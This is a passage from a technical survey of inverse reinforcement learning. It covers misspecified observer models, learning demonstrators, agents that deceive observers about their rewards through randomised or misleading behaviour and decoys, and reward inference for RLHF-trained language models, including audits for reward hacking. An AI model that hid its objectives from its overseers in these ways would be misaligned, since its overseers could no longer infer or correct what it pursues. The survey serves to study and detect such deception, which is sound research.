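The definition assumes unlimited data. Skalse and Abate consider two standards for treating rewards as equivalent. The weaker standard requires two rewards to have the same optimal policies, while the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two rewards satisfy the stricter standard exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution among next states and multiplication by a positive number. They also show that if f meets the first condition, it is robust to exactly those demonstrators that behave as f predicts for some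 reward equivalent to their true one.

A wrong temperature passes this test, because an observer who assumes twice the true temperature infers twice the true reward. In the running example, the formula for state-only rewards gives R an advantage of 1.10 at an assumed temperature of 1/2, 2.20 at the true temperature of 1 and 4.39 at 2, and the sign never changes. Predictions for new environments are also unaffected, as long as the observer keeps using the same wrong temperature. The scaling factor can vary with the reward, so the model is also robust to a demonstrator who takes more care when the stakes are higher overall.

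The size of the reward does matter when an observer compares people. Suppose a second demonstrator heads for L 63% of the time. At an assumed temperature of 1, it seems to prefer L by 1.10, half as strongly as the first demonstrator prefers R. If its true temperature is 4, it prefers L by 4.39, twice as strongly as the first prefers R. An observer who assumed a temperature of 1 and added up the two preferences to choose a room for both would wrongly choose R.

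Temperatures that vary between states are more dangerous. Suppose an agent wants to be in R. In L it pays attention and heads for R three times in four, but in R it is so distracted that it chooses between its actions with equal probability. No state-only reward fits this behaviour. Some unrestricted rewards do, but under all of them the optimal plan is to alternate between L and R. An apprentice that followed this plan would earn 1.46 under the true reward, the same as the demonstrator, whereas staying in R would earn 2.20.

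### Wrong discount factors and wrong transitions

Skalse and Abate's condition for two rewards to rank policies in the same order allows shaping with the demonstrator's own discount factor and redistribution under the true transition probabilities. An observer who is wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities may accept a reward that differs from the true one in ways the condition does not allow.

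With unrestricted rewards, a tiny mistake is enough. Suppose the observer thinks the discount factor in the running example is 0.51 instead of 0.50. The following reward then fits the demonstrator perfectly.

| State | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| L | −1.4 | −112.3 |
| R | 107.4 | 218.3 |

At the true discount factor, an agent with this reward would go to L three times in four, the opposite of what the demonstrator does. Limiting the size of the rewards gives some protection against this, as it does against small changes in the transitions.

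Larger errors can reverse the inferred preference even when rewards are modest and depend only on the state. Suppose an agent chooses between a room one step away, worth 4, and a room three steps away, worth 8. With a discount factor of 1/2, the near room is worth 2 at the moment of choice and the far room is worth 1, so the agent picks the near room 73% of the time. An observer who knows the value of the near room but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will attribute the agent's impatience to a lower reward and conclude that the far room is worth 3.57. If both rooms were one step away, this observer would expect the agent to choose the formerly distant room 40% of the time, but the agent would choose it 88% of the time.

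An observer who is wrong about the transitions may infer a reward that is slightly off or one with the wrong sign. In the running example, every action works. If the observer thinks that actions reach the intended state only 90% of the time, R's inferred advantage rises from 2.20 to 2.75. At 60% it is 10.99. At 40%, the observer believes that each action usually does the opposite of what it really does, and R's inferred advantage is −10.99. The inference depends on how well the observer's model matches the demonstrator's beliefs, which is why the agent with backwards controls caused the same problem. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate moved on from whether a model is robust to how sensitive it is.

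### Misjudging how rational the demonstrator is

The result about temperature assumes unlimited data and an observer who can scale the reward freely. With few demonstrations and a prior that makes very large rewards improbable, a wrong temperature can do more damage. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for a new Bayesian method that returns a probability distribution over rewards. The method uses Ramachandran and Amir's model of errors, with a rationality coefficient β that acts as the inverse of the temperature.

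In the main tests, the method received the same β that had generated the demonstrations. Across 100 random gridworlds of 64 cells, with five short demonstrations in each, its 90% credible intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for an earlier approximate method. An observer who has to guess β can't assume the intervals will be as well calibrated.

For the sensitivity test, Bajgar and colleagues chose four values of β, ranging from nearly random to optimal behaviour, and trained the method with every combination of true and assumed value. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and compared the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the truly optimal action. With little data, underestimating the demonstrator's rationality gave the best results. They conclude that a slight underestimate appears safer than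 an overestimate.

That makes sense, because an observer who expects almost no mistakes has to interpret each one as a preference. But the evidence is thin. The test appears in a supplement that reviewers may not have checked, it covers one method in gridworlds, and it measures predicted actions rather than the accuracy of the reward.

### Bounding errors instead of modelling them

Kim and colleagues require only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible expected reward, so the observer does not have to specify how the demonstrator errs. Each limit is a linear constraint that rules out every reward under which that demonstrator's shortfall would exceed the limit. The observer keeps the rewards that satisfy the constraints for all the demonstrators. Adding demonstrators can shrink this feasible set but not enlarge it.

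Kim and colleagues scale rewards so that they are never negative and sum to one over all state-action pairs. If the reward in the running example depends only on the state, R's advantage over L can then be at most 1/2, which is also its true value, and the demonstrator's shortfall is 1/16. An observer who sets the limit on the shortfall at exactly 1/16 can conclude only that R is somewhere between 1/6 worse than L and 1/2 better. Adding a second demonstrator, who heads for R nine times in ten and has a shortfall of 1/40, narrows the range so that R can be at most 1/18 worse. MaxEnt IRL would give a single number from the first demonstrator alone, but only by assuming how errors depend on the reward.

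The weaker assumption gives some protection. The agent with backwards controls, which wants L but keeps ending up in R, has a shortfall of 3/16. If the observer sets the limit at 3/16, the feasible set contains every reward, so the observer makes no mistake but learns nothing. If the observer assumes the agent is competent and sets the limit at 1/16, the set excludes the true reward. The limit is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because behaviour alone does not reveal how well someone does by their own standards. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data.

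They prove two guarantees, both assuming that the limits do not exclude the true answer. Under the first, the remaining error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the optimal occupancy measure and their declared limits are small. The second does not require a near-optimal demonstrator, but the demonstrators must together cover enough of the environment to expose every seriously wrong reward. They also construct cases where the first guarantee becomes arbitrarily tight while a version of MaxEnt IRL with a fixed temperature for each demonstrator keeps an error of constant size.

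Their gridworld experiment shows how this can happen. The grid had 400 cells and 20 shortcut portals. In one set-up, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an expert who knew all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal and otherwise took the best route that ignored portals. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories. The table shows how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short of the best possible under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better.

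| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly knowledgeable | MaxEnt IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | MaxEnt IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second set-up, 19 of the 20 demonstrators walk past any given portal. MaxEnt IRL treats this common behaviour as evidence that walking past is rewarding. Adding more demonstrators of the same kind does not correct the mistake, because their errors are shared habits and the model assumes that errors are independent.

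A constant reward would get a perfect score of zero on this measure. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues select, from the feasible set, a reward that separates the demonstrators as widely as possible from a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse. Some of the method's advantage may come from the extra information this baseline provides.

Their second experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to evaluate answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the others. They measured how often the trained model rated a perfect answer above one with at most one error; a constant reward would score 0.5. Over 10 runs, the feasible-set method averaged 0.702, rising from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. MaxEnt IRL averaged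 0.323, so its model rated the flawed answer higher about two times in three.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Someone new to a task makes fewer mistakes with practice, so no single policy describes their behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film service user who tries several genres before finding out that they like thrillers. The paper proves what an observer can infer under two assumptions about the learner.

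The weaker assumption is that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero. As with an optimal demonstrator, the observer can then identify the best action but not, in general, how much better it is than the others. A learner that always picks the first action has no regret if that action is the only good one, and also none if all actions are equally good. Any estimate of the rewards must therefore be badly wrong in at least one of these cases, however long the observer watches. Finding a good action is easier. If there is a single repeated choice with rewards between 0 and 1, an observer who always chooses the learner's previous action loses at most 1 more in total than the learner.

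The stronger assumption is that the learner chooses with exponential odds based on its current estimates, and that these estimates converge to the truth. The observer can then estimate each action's reward relative to the average by counting how often the learner has taken each action over its whole history, taking logarithms of the counts, subtracting their average and dividing by β. The learner's early choices distort the counts, but this effect fades as the history grows. Suppose a learner with β = 1 chooses at random 100 times and then picks the better of two options 75% of the time. The true difference in reward is ln 3, or 1.10. On average, the estimated difference is 0.97 after 1,000 choices and 1.09 after 10,000. A wrong β again only rescales the result.

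Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of choices if the learner's average error shrinks at that rate. The bound gets worse when the learner seldom takes some action. With several states, the method recovers the value of each action, not the reward itself. The researchers concede that the exponential model is a poor account of limited human reasoning, because an agent would need perfect estimates of its options to follow it exactly.

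A demonstrator who is still learning acts on beliefs that may be false, so *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) tries to recover those beliefs. It considers a gambler at a row of slot machines who uses Thompson sampling, picking each machine about as often as they think it is likely to be the best. The randomness in the gambler's choices then reflects uncertainty, not carelessness. Suppose the gambler chooses the first of two machines 75% of the time. Before any play, if their belief about each machine's average payout has a standard deviation of 1, this implies that they expect the first to pay 0.95 more. After 99 tries on each machine, with payouts that also have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of each belief has fallen to 0.1, and the same 75% implies an expected difference of only 0.095. MaxEnt IRL with a fixed temperature would infer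 the same preference both times.

An observer who knows the gambler's initial uncertainty and the noise in the payouts can work out the gambler's current uncertainty by counting plays, without seeing any payouts. With more machines there is no simple formula for Thompson sampling, so Petriconi and colleagues replace it with similar strategies that the observer can invert exactly. The observer must also estimate the gambler's current probability of choosing each machine, which keeps changing. One solution is to watch a gambler who updates their beliefs only after each batch of plays. With four machines and 20 batches of 1,000 plays, every estimated probability is within about six percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence.

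The inference works only while the gambler is still exploring. Once they play one machine almost all the time, a small error in the estimated probabilities becomes a large error in the inferred belief. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds where both the chosen machine and the favourite have a substantial probability. In 100 simulations with four machines, such rounds became rare as the learners settled on a favourite. When the observer used the formula for a strategy slightly different from the learner's, the error stayed bounded but did not vanish.

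Recovering the machines' true payouts is harder still. The number of times a good gambler tries an inferior machine grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the total number of plays. An earlier result that Petriconi and colleagues cite sets a lower bound on any observer's error in this case. Going from a thousand plays to a million doubles the logarithm but lowers that bound by only about 30%.

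## Demonstrators who hide their preferences (from 2024)

The demonstrators in earlier sections behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but people often change their behaviour when they know someone will draw conclusions from it. A driving instructor exaggerates her mirror checks so that the pupil will notice them. A collector at a flea market walks past the vase she wants so that the dealer won't raise the price. MaxEnt IRL doesn't allow for demonstrators who try to help or hinder the observer's inference in these ways.

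### Demonstrators who teach

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied demonstrators who help the learner. They modeled a person and a robot as players in a game where both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. She may therefore gain by giving up a little reward now to show the robot what she wants.

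In their smallest example, the person makes two items, in any combination of paperclips and staples, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. The robot initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects such an expert concludes that θ is below one half, probably well below, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

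She should make one paperclip and one staple when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. She and the robot then produce 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. If she makes only staples, they produce 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), which is less than 51 when θ is above 41/92. By symmetry, making only paperclips is worth less than 51 when θ is below 51/92. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, so expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects it.

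Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran an experiment on a grid, with a reward that was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 known features. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of each episode. The robot inferred a reward with MaxEnt IRL, then started from a random cell and acted alone. In one condition, the person collected as much reward as possible. In the other, she balanced reward against teaching by choosing a path with feature totals close to the averages the robot would expect from someone with her reward.

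In tests on 500 randomly drawn rewards, teaching beat expert demonstration on all three measures: the reward the robot lost, the error in the reward it inferred, and the error in the distribution over paths that this reward implied. In one illustration with two valuable areas, the expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little about the other, while the teacher visits both. However, the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path, and a human teacher would have to guess.

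The teacher did best when the robot expected a moderate amount of error. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many rewards that make the same path optimal. In the two-state example, suppose the observer assumes a temperature of 1. An agent that never slips would have to go to L on purpose one time in four for the observer to infer that R is worth exactly ln 9 more than L.

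### Hiding by acting at random

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes deceptive reinforcement learning as the dual problem of IRL, meaning that the agent tries to defeat the inference, not that the problems are dual in the linear-programming sense. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) borrow a distinction from military theory between hiding the truth and showing something false.

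An obvious way to hide preferences is to act more randomly. For example, rangers who always patrol the areas with the most animals would show poachers where to go, so the rangers might vary their routes as much as they can while still protecting the animals reasonably well. In 2006, Praveen Paruchuri and three co-authors proposed an algorithm for this purpose. It finds the policy with the highest entropy among those that earn at least a chosen minimum reward.

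Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri later showed in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) that this does not work against MaxEnt IRL, by proving that the observer still recovers the correct ranking of all policies.

The proof has two steps. Let c be the minimum reward. The demonstrator maximises causal entropy H̄(d) over all valid occupancy measures, subject to Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) ≥ c. Attaching a multiplier λ to the minimum gives

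H̄(d) + λ (Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − c).

The constraints are linear and the entropy is strictly concave, so for the right value of λ, the occupancy measure that maximises this expression also solves the original problem. Since λc is constant, maximising the expression is the same as maximising entropy plus the expected value of λr. The randomised policy is therefore exactly soft-optimal for the reward λr at temperature 1. If c is greater than the expected reward of a completely random policy, λ is positive.

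In the second step, the observer applies MaxEnt IRL and obtains some reward r̃ with the same soft-optimal policy. This reward can differ from λr only by potential shaping, which shifts every policy's expected reward by the same amount. Since λ is positive, r̃ ranks all policies exactly as r does. Chirra and colleagues take this step by citing Skalse and Abate's theorem about misjudged temperatures. A lower minimum makes the behaviour more random but changes only λ. (The theorem as stated also covers a minimum equal to the highest possible reward. The proof fails there, because no finite λ gives a policy that never errs.)

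In the running example, a minimum of about 0.70 halves the weight on reward. The probability of heading for R falls from 0.75 to 0.634, and the formula for state-only rewards then gives a gap of ln 3, about 1.10. The observer underestimates the preference by half but still infers that the demonstrator prefers R.

Randomness therefore hides how strong a preference is, and it also delays the observer in working out which state is preferred. Suppose the observer guesses that the demonstrator prefers the state it heads for more often. If the demonstrator heads for its preferred state with probability 0.75, the observer needs about nine recorded choices to be right 95% of the time. At 0.634 the observer needs about 35. If the demonstrator reduces the weight on reward to a tenth, the probability is 0.527 and the observer needs about 900. But the demonstrator's normalised reward is then only 0.58,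 barely more than the 0.55 it would get by tossing a coin.

### Misleading behaviour

A demonstrator that signals a false preference can do more damage. Suppose the demonstrator in the running example still values R at ln 9 but wants the observer to believe that it prefers L, so it heads for R only one time in four from either state. The formula for state-only rewards now gives 2 ln(1/3), which is −ln 9. The fit is perfect, as it would be for any policy that gives every action some probability.

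| Behaviour | Probability of heading for R | Normalised reward | Inferred advantage of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.75 | 0.82 | 2.20 |
| More random | 0.634 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Misleading | 0.25 | 0.27 | −2.20 |

The demonstrator loses two thirds of its reward by pretending to prefer L. In this environment, its reward is proportional to its probability of heading for R, and the observer infers a preference for L only when that probability is below one half. To make the observer infer this, the demonstrator therefore has to accept less reward than it would get by choosing at random.

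An agent would accept such a loss only if it gained something from the observer's mistake. Liu and colleagues and Chirra and colleagues both represent this gain by adding a second term to the reward. Let m(s, a) be what the demonstrator gains or loses, because of what the observer will believe, when it takes action a in state s. The demonstrator then maximises

Σ d(s, a) (r(s, a) + m(s, a)) + τ H̄(d).

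This is the objective of a soft-optimal agent with the reward r + m. MaxEnt IRL therefore returns r + m, the preference plus the motive to hide it, up to potential shaping. In the example, being in R is worth ln 9 and the observer infers −ln 9, so the motive must contribute −2 ln 9, a penalty of about 4.39 for each step in R.

The same formula explains why demonstrators hide so little by acting randomly. Their motive for hiding only adds weight to entropy, so the inferred reward is wrong only in scale. A motive that favours some states over others, however, can change the ranking of policies.

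The behaviour reveals only the sum of the two terms. An agent that honestly prefers L by ln 9 would produce the same data, and so would one that values R at a million but has a slightly larger reason not to be seen there. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty in separating a planner from a reward, but here the demonstrator may be exploiting it.

The sum r + m is the right answer for some purposes, because the demonstrator does want to hide and the sum correctly predicts what it will do while it believes someone is watching. The prediction fails when the motive disappears. Suppose the demonstrator thinks it is alone and goes back to heading for R three times in four, while the observer still forecasts one in four. The observer's average log loss is then 1.11 per choice, compared with 0.69 for an observer who gives the two options equal odds. An apprentice that maximised the inferred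 reward in order to help would stay in L for ever and earn nothing under the demonstrator's real reward.

The formula also assumes that the motive depends only on the current state and action. But what a demonstrator gains from a choice often depends on what the observer already believes, so its behaviour depends on the whole history. Some memoryless policy still has the same occupancy measure, and MaxEnt IRL still finds a reward for that policy, but the observer can't recover r by subtracting a fixed motive.

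### Tests on simulated and human observers

Chirra and colleagues compared randomised and misleading behaviour in small simulated environments, including random MDPs with 28 to 40 states, two standard types of gridworld, and a security task in which an administrator switches between 25 network configurations. The observer used MaxEnt IRL and knew the agent's exact occupancy measure. The table gives the average correlation between the inferred and true rewards, so a low number means the agent hid its reward well. The ranges cover different versions of the misleading agent.

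| Environment | Randomised | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 0.98 | 0.43 to 0.77 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 × 5 | 0.90 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Frozen Lake, 10 × 10 | 0.56 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| Four Rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.77 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Four Rooms, 13 × 13 | 0.41 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Network security | 0.09 | 0.22 to 0.46 |

Misleading behaviour hid the reward better in every environment except the last, network security. According to the paper's text, it did so in all of them, but the paper's own figures contradict this.

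The randomised agents also hid their rewards better in the larger grids and the security task than one might expect from the theorem. Potential shaping can lower the correlation without changing how the reward ranks policies, so a low correlation does not refute the theorem. But Chirra and colleagues also used a distance measure that ignores shaping and rescaling. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance was 0.04 in the random MDPs and 0.70 in the security task, so shaping alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Perhaps the observer's algorithm did not fit the behaviour well in the security task.

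Chirra and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to what the theorem is about. They gave an observer only 10 demonstrations from a randomised agent and had it infer a reward with IQ-Learn. They then measured how much true reward an agent would earn by behaving optimally for the inferred one. In random MDPs, Frozen Lake and the security task, that agent earned almost the maximum, even when the demonstrator had accepted a very low minimum reward. A poacher who inferred rewards this way would know where to go, even with a poor estimate of the number of animals in each area.

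In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues simulated a computer network of five agents, some real and some decoys. An observer watched the network, used IRL to infer how valuable each agent was, and attacked the one that seemed most valuable. The network misled observers whether they used Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, MaxEnt IRL, or a neural-network version of MaxEnt IRL.

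The neural-network observer had 500 recordings of 500 steps each. It picked a real agent in at least 99 of 100 runs when the network of agents behaved honestly. The observer picked a targeted decoy every time when the agents tried to direct suspicion towards particular decoys. At the lowest strengths of deception that Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues judged successful, the network of agents kept between 98.04% and 99.99% of its best possible reward.

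Those percentages depend heavily on the simulation's setup, which gave each decoy only 1% of a real agent's rewards. In a network with one real agent and four decoys, the decoys account for about 4% of the available reward, so the network loses little when they behave oddly. The demonstrator in the running example has no choices that affect its reward so little, so it loses two thirds of its reward by pretending. The result shows that a demonstrator can pretend with little loss when much of its visible behaviour hardly matters to it, but it gives no reason to expect 98% elsewhere.

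Stronger deception was not always more effective either. In one set-up, the network was designed to produce any false conclusion about which agent was real. At a moderate strength, the neural-network observer never found the one real agent. At more than twice that strength, it found the agent in 42 of 100 runs, about twice as often as guessing would.

Liu and colleagues asked 69 participants, who knew they might be deceived, to watch an agent move across a map and judge which of several destinations it was heading for. Participants identified the true destination less reliably when the agent was deceptive than when it was honest, but the destination became clearer as they saw more of the route. Chirra and colleagues point out that hiding a destination during a single journey is a different problem from hiding a reward over many. An observer who sees several complete journeys to the same place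 can identify the destination from where they end.

### Allowing for the motive to hide

An observer who knows the motive can correct for it by subtracting −2 ln 9 from the inferred −ln 9, which gives ln 9, the demonstrator's true preference for R. But if the demonstrator really does prefer L, the same subtraction wrongly gives a preference for R. The observer therefore has to estimate the motive from something other than the behaviour.

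One approach is to work out what the demonstrator would gain from a false belief. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, do this for a simulated buyer and seller. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange, at different distances, and eats it. The seller sees the choice and the distances, infers which fruit the buyer likes, and sets the prices for a second round. Neither agent receives any reward for deceiving or for detecting deception. They differ only in how far they think ahead:

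- The simplest buyer ignores the seller, and the simplest seller applies Bayesian IRL to the buyer's choice.
- A more sophisticated buyer predicts that inference and distorts its first choice when a better price later makes up for the loss.
- A seller who expects this reinterprets the choice or disregards it.
- A still more sophisticated buyer takes advantage of whatever influence its choice still has on that seller.

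Each level of reasoning gives the other side a reason to go one level further. The seller's correction works if the seller has judged the buyer's level correctly. A seller who misjudges it applies the wrong behavioural model, as does an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor.

Suspecting that some demonstrators hide their preferences doesn't tell an observer how far to trust their behaviour. Suppose half of all demonstrators want L and half want R, and a fraction f of those who want R imitate the ones who want L. Among demonstrators who appear to prefer L, the share who actually want R is f/(1 + f). If one in ten of those who want R is hiding it, the share is 9%, and the observer can mostly take the behaviour at face value. If all of them are hiding it, the share is 50%, and the behaviour is worthless as evidence. But once observers ignore the behaviour, demonstrators who want R gain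 nothing by giving up R to mislead them. They would go back to heading for R, and their behaviour would become informative again.

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) analyses this kind of contest as a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. An attacker in a computer network has a goal that the defender does not know, such as obtaining payment details or disrupting physical equipment. To infer the goal with Bayes' theorem, the defender would need to know how likely each action is under each goal. That depends on how the attacker has chosen to disguise itself, which the defender can't see.

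Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a defence that does as well as possible against the worst-case attacker and adapts during the game. The defender never has to decide what the attacker wants before acting. In their simulations, this did better than inferring a reward from earlier equilibrium behaviour and treating it as fixed. The method requires a known list of possible goals, prior probabilities that both sides agree on, and completely opposed interests. But many people who hide a preference have interests that only partly conflict with the observer's, as with the collector and the dealer, who both want the sale to go through.

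Too much suspicion also hurts agents whose interests are not completely opposed. In the simulations in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents lost reward because they came to believe that an honest partner was trying to trick them.

Chirra and colleagues tested two observers who knew that the agent visited some places only to mislead them. Each observer grouped the agent's visits into clusters and inferred a reward from just one cluster. One picked the cluster at random and the other picked the most visited one. Both did worse than an observer who applied IRL to all the behaviour. Chirra and colleagues take this as evidence that plain IRL is the observer's dominant strategy.

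That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. Neither observer considered what the agent stood to gain, and picking a cluster at random is a weak strategy. A fairer test would give the observer at least a rough model of the agent's motive. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues also leave observers who expect deception to future work. These two studies therefore mostly measure how deception affects observers who do not expect it, in small simulated environments with agents trained to deceive.

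### Changing the environment

An observer could also watch the demonstrator in a second environment and check whether one reward explains both sets of behaviour. But a demonstrator that pretends to have the same reward in both environments will pass this test. The table shows three demonstrators in the running example, before and after the two actions swap effects. All three really value R at ln 9.

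| When it pretends to prefer L | Heads for R originally | Heads for R after the swap | Reward that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 25% | 25% | L is worth 2.20 more than R |
| Only before the swap | 25% | 75% | L and R are worth the same, and it likes "stay" in L and "move" in R |
| Before the swap, and afterwards only in R | 25% | 75% from L, 25% from R | None |

The second demonstrator gives up its pretence completely and still passes, because the observer can explain the change as a liking for certain actions. Only the third demonstrator fails, because no reward can explain its inconsistency. If the observer assumed that rewards depend only on the state, the second would fail too, but so would an honest agent that likes those actions.

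A more promising check is to calculate how much a demonstrator would lose by pretending. Suppose R is really worth g more than L, where g ≥ 0. An honest soft-optimal agent that starts in L obtains a discounted total of 2 ln(1 + e^(g/2)) in reward and entropy. If it heads for R only one time in four, it obtains g/4 + 1.12. The difference is the loss from pretending, and it rises with g. An observer who can set an upper bound on what the deception is worth to the demonstrator can therefore set one on g.

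| Most that the deception could be worth | Most that R could be worth over L |
|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1.10 | 2.20 |
| 2.38 | 4.39 |

If fooling the observer is worth less than 0.26 to the demonstrator, an agent that heads for L three times in four really does prefer L. If fooling the observer could be worth 2.38, the agent might prefer R twice as strongly as the original demonstrator did. This reasoning is similar to the previous section's argument about limits on shortfalls, but the limit now comes from the value of the deception instead of the demonstrator's competence.

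Observers who can choose what to watch should therefore look for situations where a demonstrator would lose a lot by pretending. The dealer learns little when the collector walks past the vase, because she can always come back. He learns much more if another customer is about to buy it and she still does nothing. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies the related problem of when behaviour in a game reveals enough about a player's reward for others to make good decisions. It measures the remaining ambiguity by how much an observer would lose by acting on the inferred reward. In its experiments, choosing which interactions to observe improved both the inferred rewards and the decisions based on them.

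The observer can't easily choose situations by how much the demonstrator would lose by pretending, because that loss depends on the preferences the observer is trying to infer. The collector loses much by walking away from the vase only if they want it. The observer needs to know at least one potential loss independently, such as a sum of money the demonstrator would have to forgo, and needs some reason to believe that the demonstrator cares about it.

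## Inferring the objectives of language models (2024 to 2026)

Someone observing a person has to guess how that person's reward leads to behaviour. With many language models there is less to guess, because the developers chose the relationship when they designed the training. Late in training, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and an algorithm trains the language model to score well on the reward model. The developers also penalise the language model for drifting from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself, because it might otherwise produce strange text that scores well.

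### The reward as a log ratio

In this setting the prompt x is the state, a whole response y is the action, and the episode ends after one response. For each prompt, training maximises

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − τ Σ π(y|x) ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the reference model, and τ is the penalty weight, which most papers write as β. Multiplying out the logarithm shows that this is the MaxEnt objective at temperature τ, with an extra reward of τ ln π_ref(y|x). The optimum is therefore a soft-optimal policy:

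π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ ln( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + τ ln Z(x).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) took the optimum from earlier work and used the second formula to train language models on human comparisons without a separate reward model. An observer can instead use the formula to work out the reward from the two models.

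Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B.

| Response | Reference model | Trained model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.47 |

The log ratios differ by ln 4, about 1.39, so A earned τ ln 4 more reward than B. An observer who looked only at the trained model would see that it gives A and B equal probability and infer that they earned equal reward.

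The term τ ln Z(x) cancels in this comparison, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) sets out for any two responses to the same prompt. The observer can't recover it from the two models. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) identifies it as the value of the starting state, which is the most reward, after subtracting the penalty, that any model could obtain from that prompt. The observer can therefore tell which of two poems written for the same prompt earned more, but not whether a good poem earned more than good tax advice. This is the familiar ambiguity of one free number per state. If the observer treats each word as a separate action, potential shaping can also move reward between words, so the formula scores a whole response without showing which words earned the score.

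A wrong penalty weight, like a wrong temperature, changes only the scale of the inferred reward. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and the weight by the same positive number leaves the optimum unchanged.

### Early stopping and unknown reference models

Real training stops before it reaches the optimum. Suppose it stops when the probability of A has risen from 0.2 to 0.4 instead of the optimal 0.5. The model has then achieved 90% of the possible improvement in its training objective, but the log ratios differ by only 0.98, so the observer underestimates the reward difference by 29%.

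This is worse than a wrong penalty weight because training affects some responses more than others, whereas a wrong weight would only scale every reward by the same factor. If the reference model gives a response a probability of one in a million, an algorithm that samples 10,000 responses has about a 1% chance of producing it, so its reward has almost no direct effect. Its probability may still change, because training on other responses alters the whole network, and the observer would mistake that change for the effect of a reward.

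A wrong reference model can distort the inferred rewards more. If the observer in the example substitutes a related model that gives A a probability of 0.6, the log ratios differ by −0.41, and B seems to have earned more. Without a reference model, the trained model's even split is consistent with any reward difference. When the original is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fit a substitute to the responses that people preferred. That is reasonable for training a new model, but reconstructing past training requires the reference model that the developers used.

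The observer also has to know the form of the penalty. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that the optimum changes if training uses several reference models or if the penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction.

### Three audits with known answers

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to reconstruct the reward used to train models to be less toxic. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, inferred a probability distribution over rewards for the same task, instead of a single reward. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used an inferred reward to look for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward model to score well without giving better answers.

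| Study | Models | Behavioural model | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
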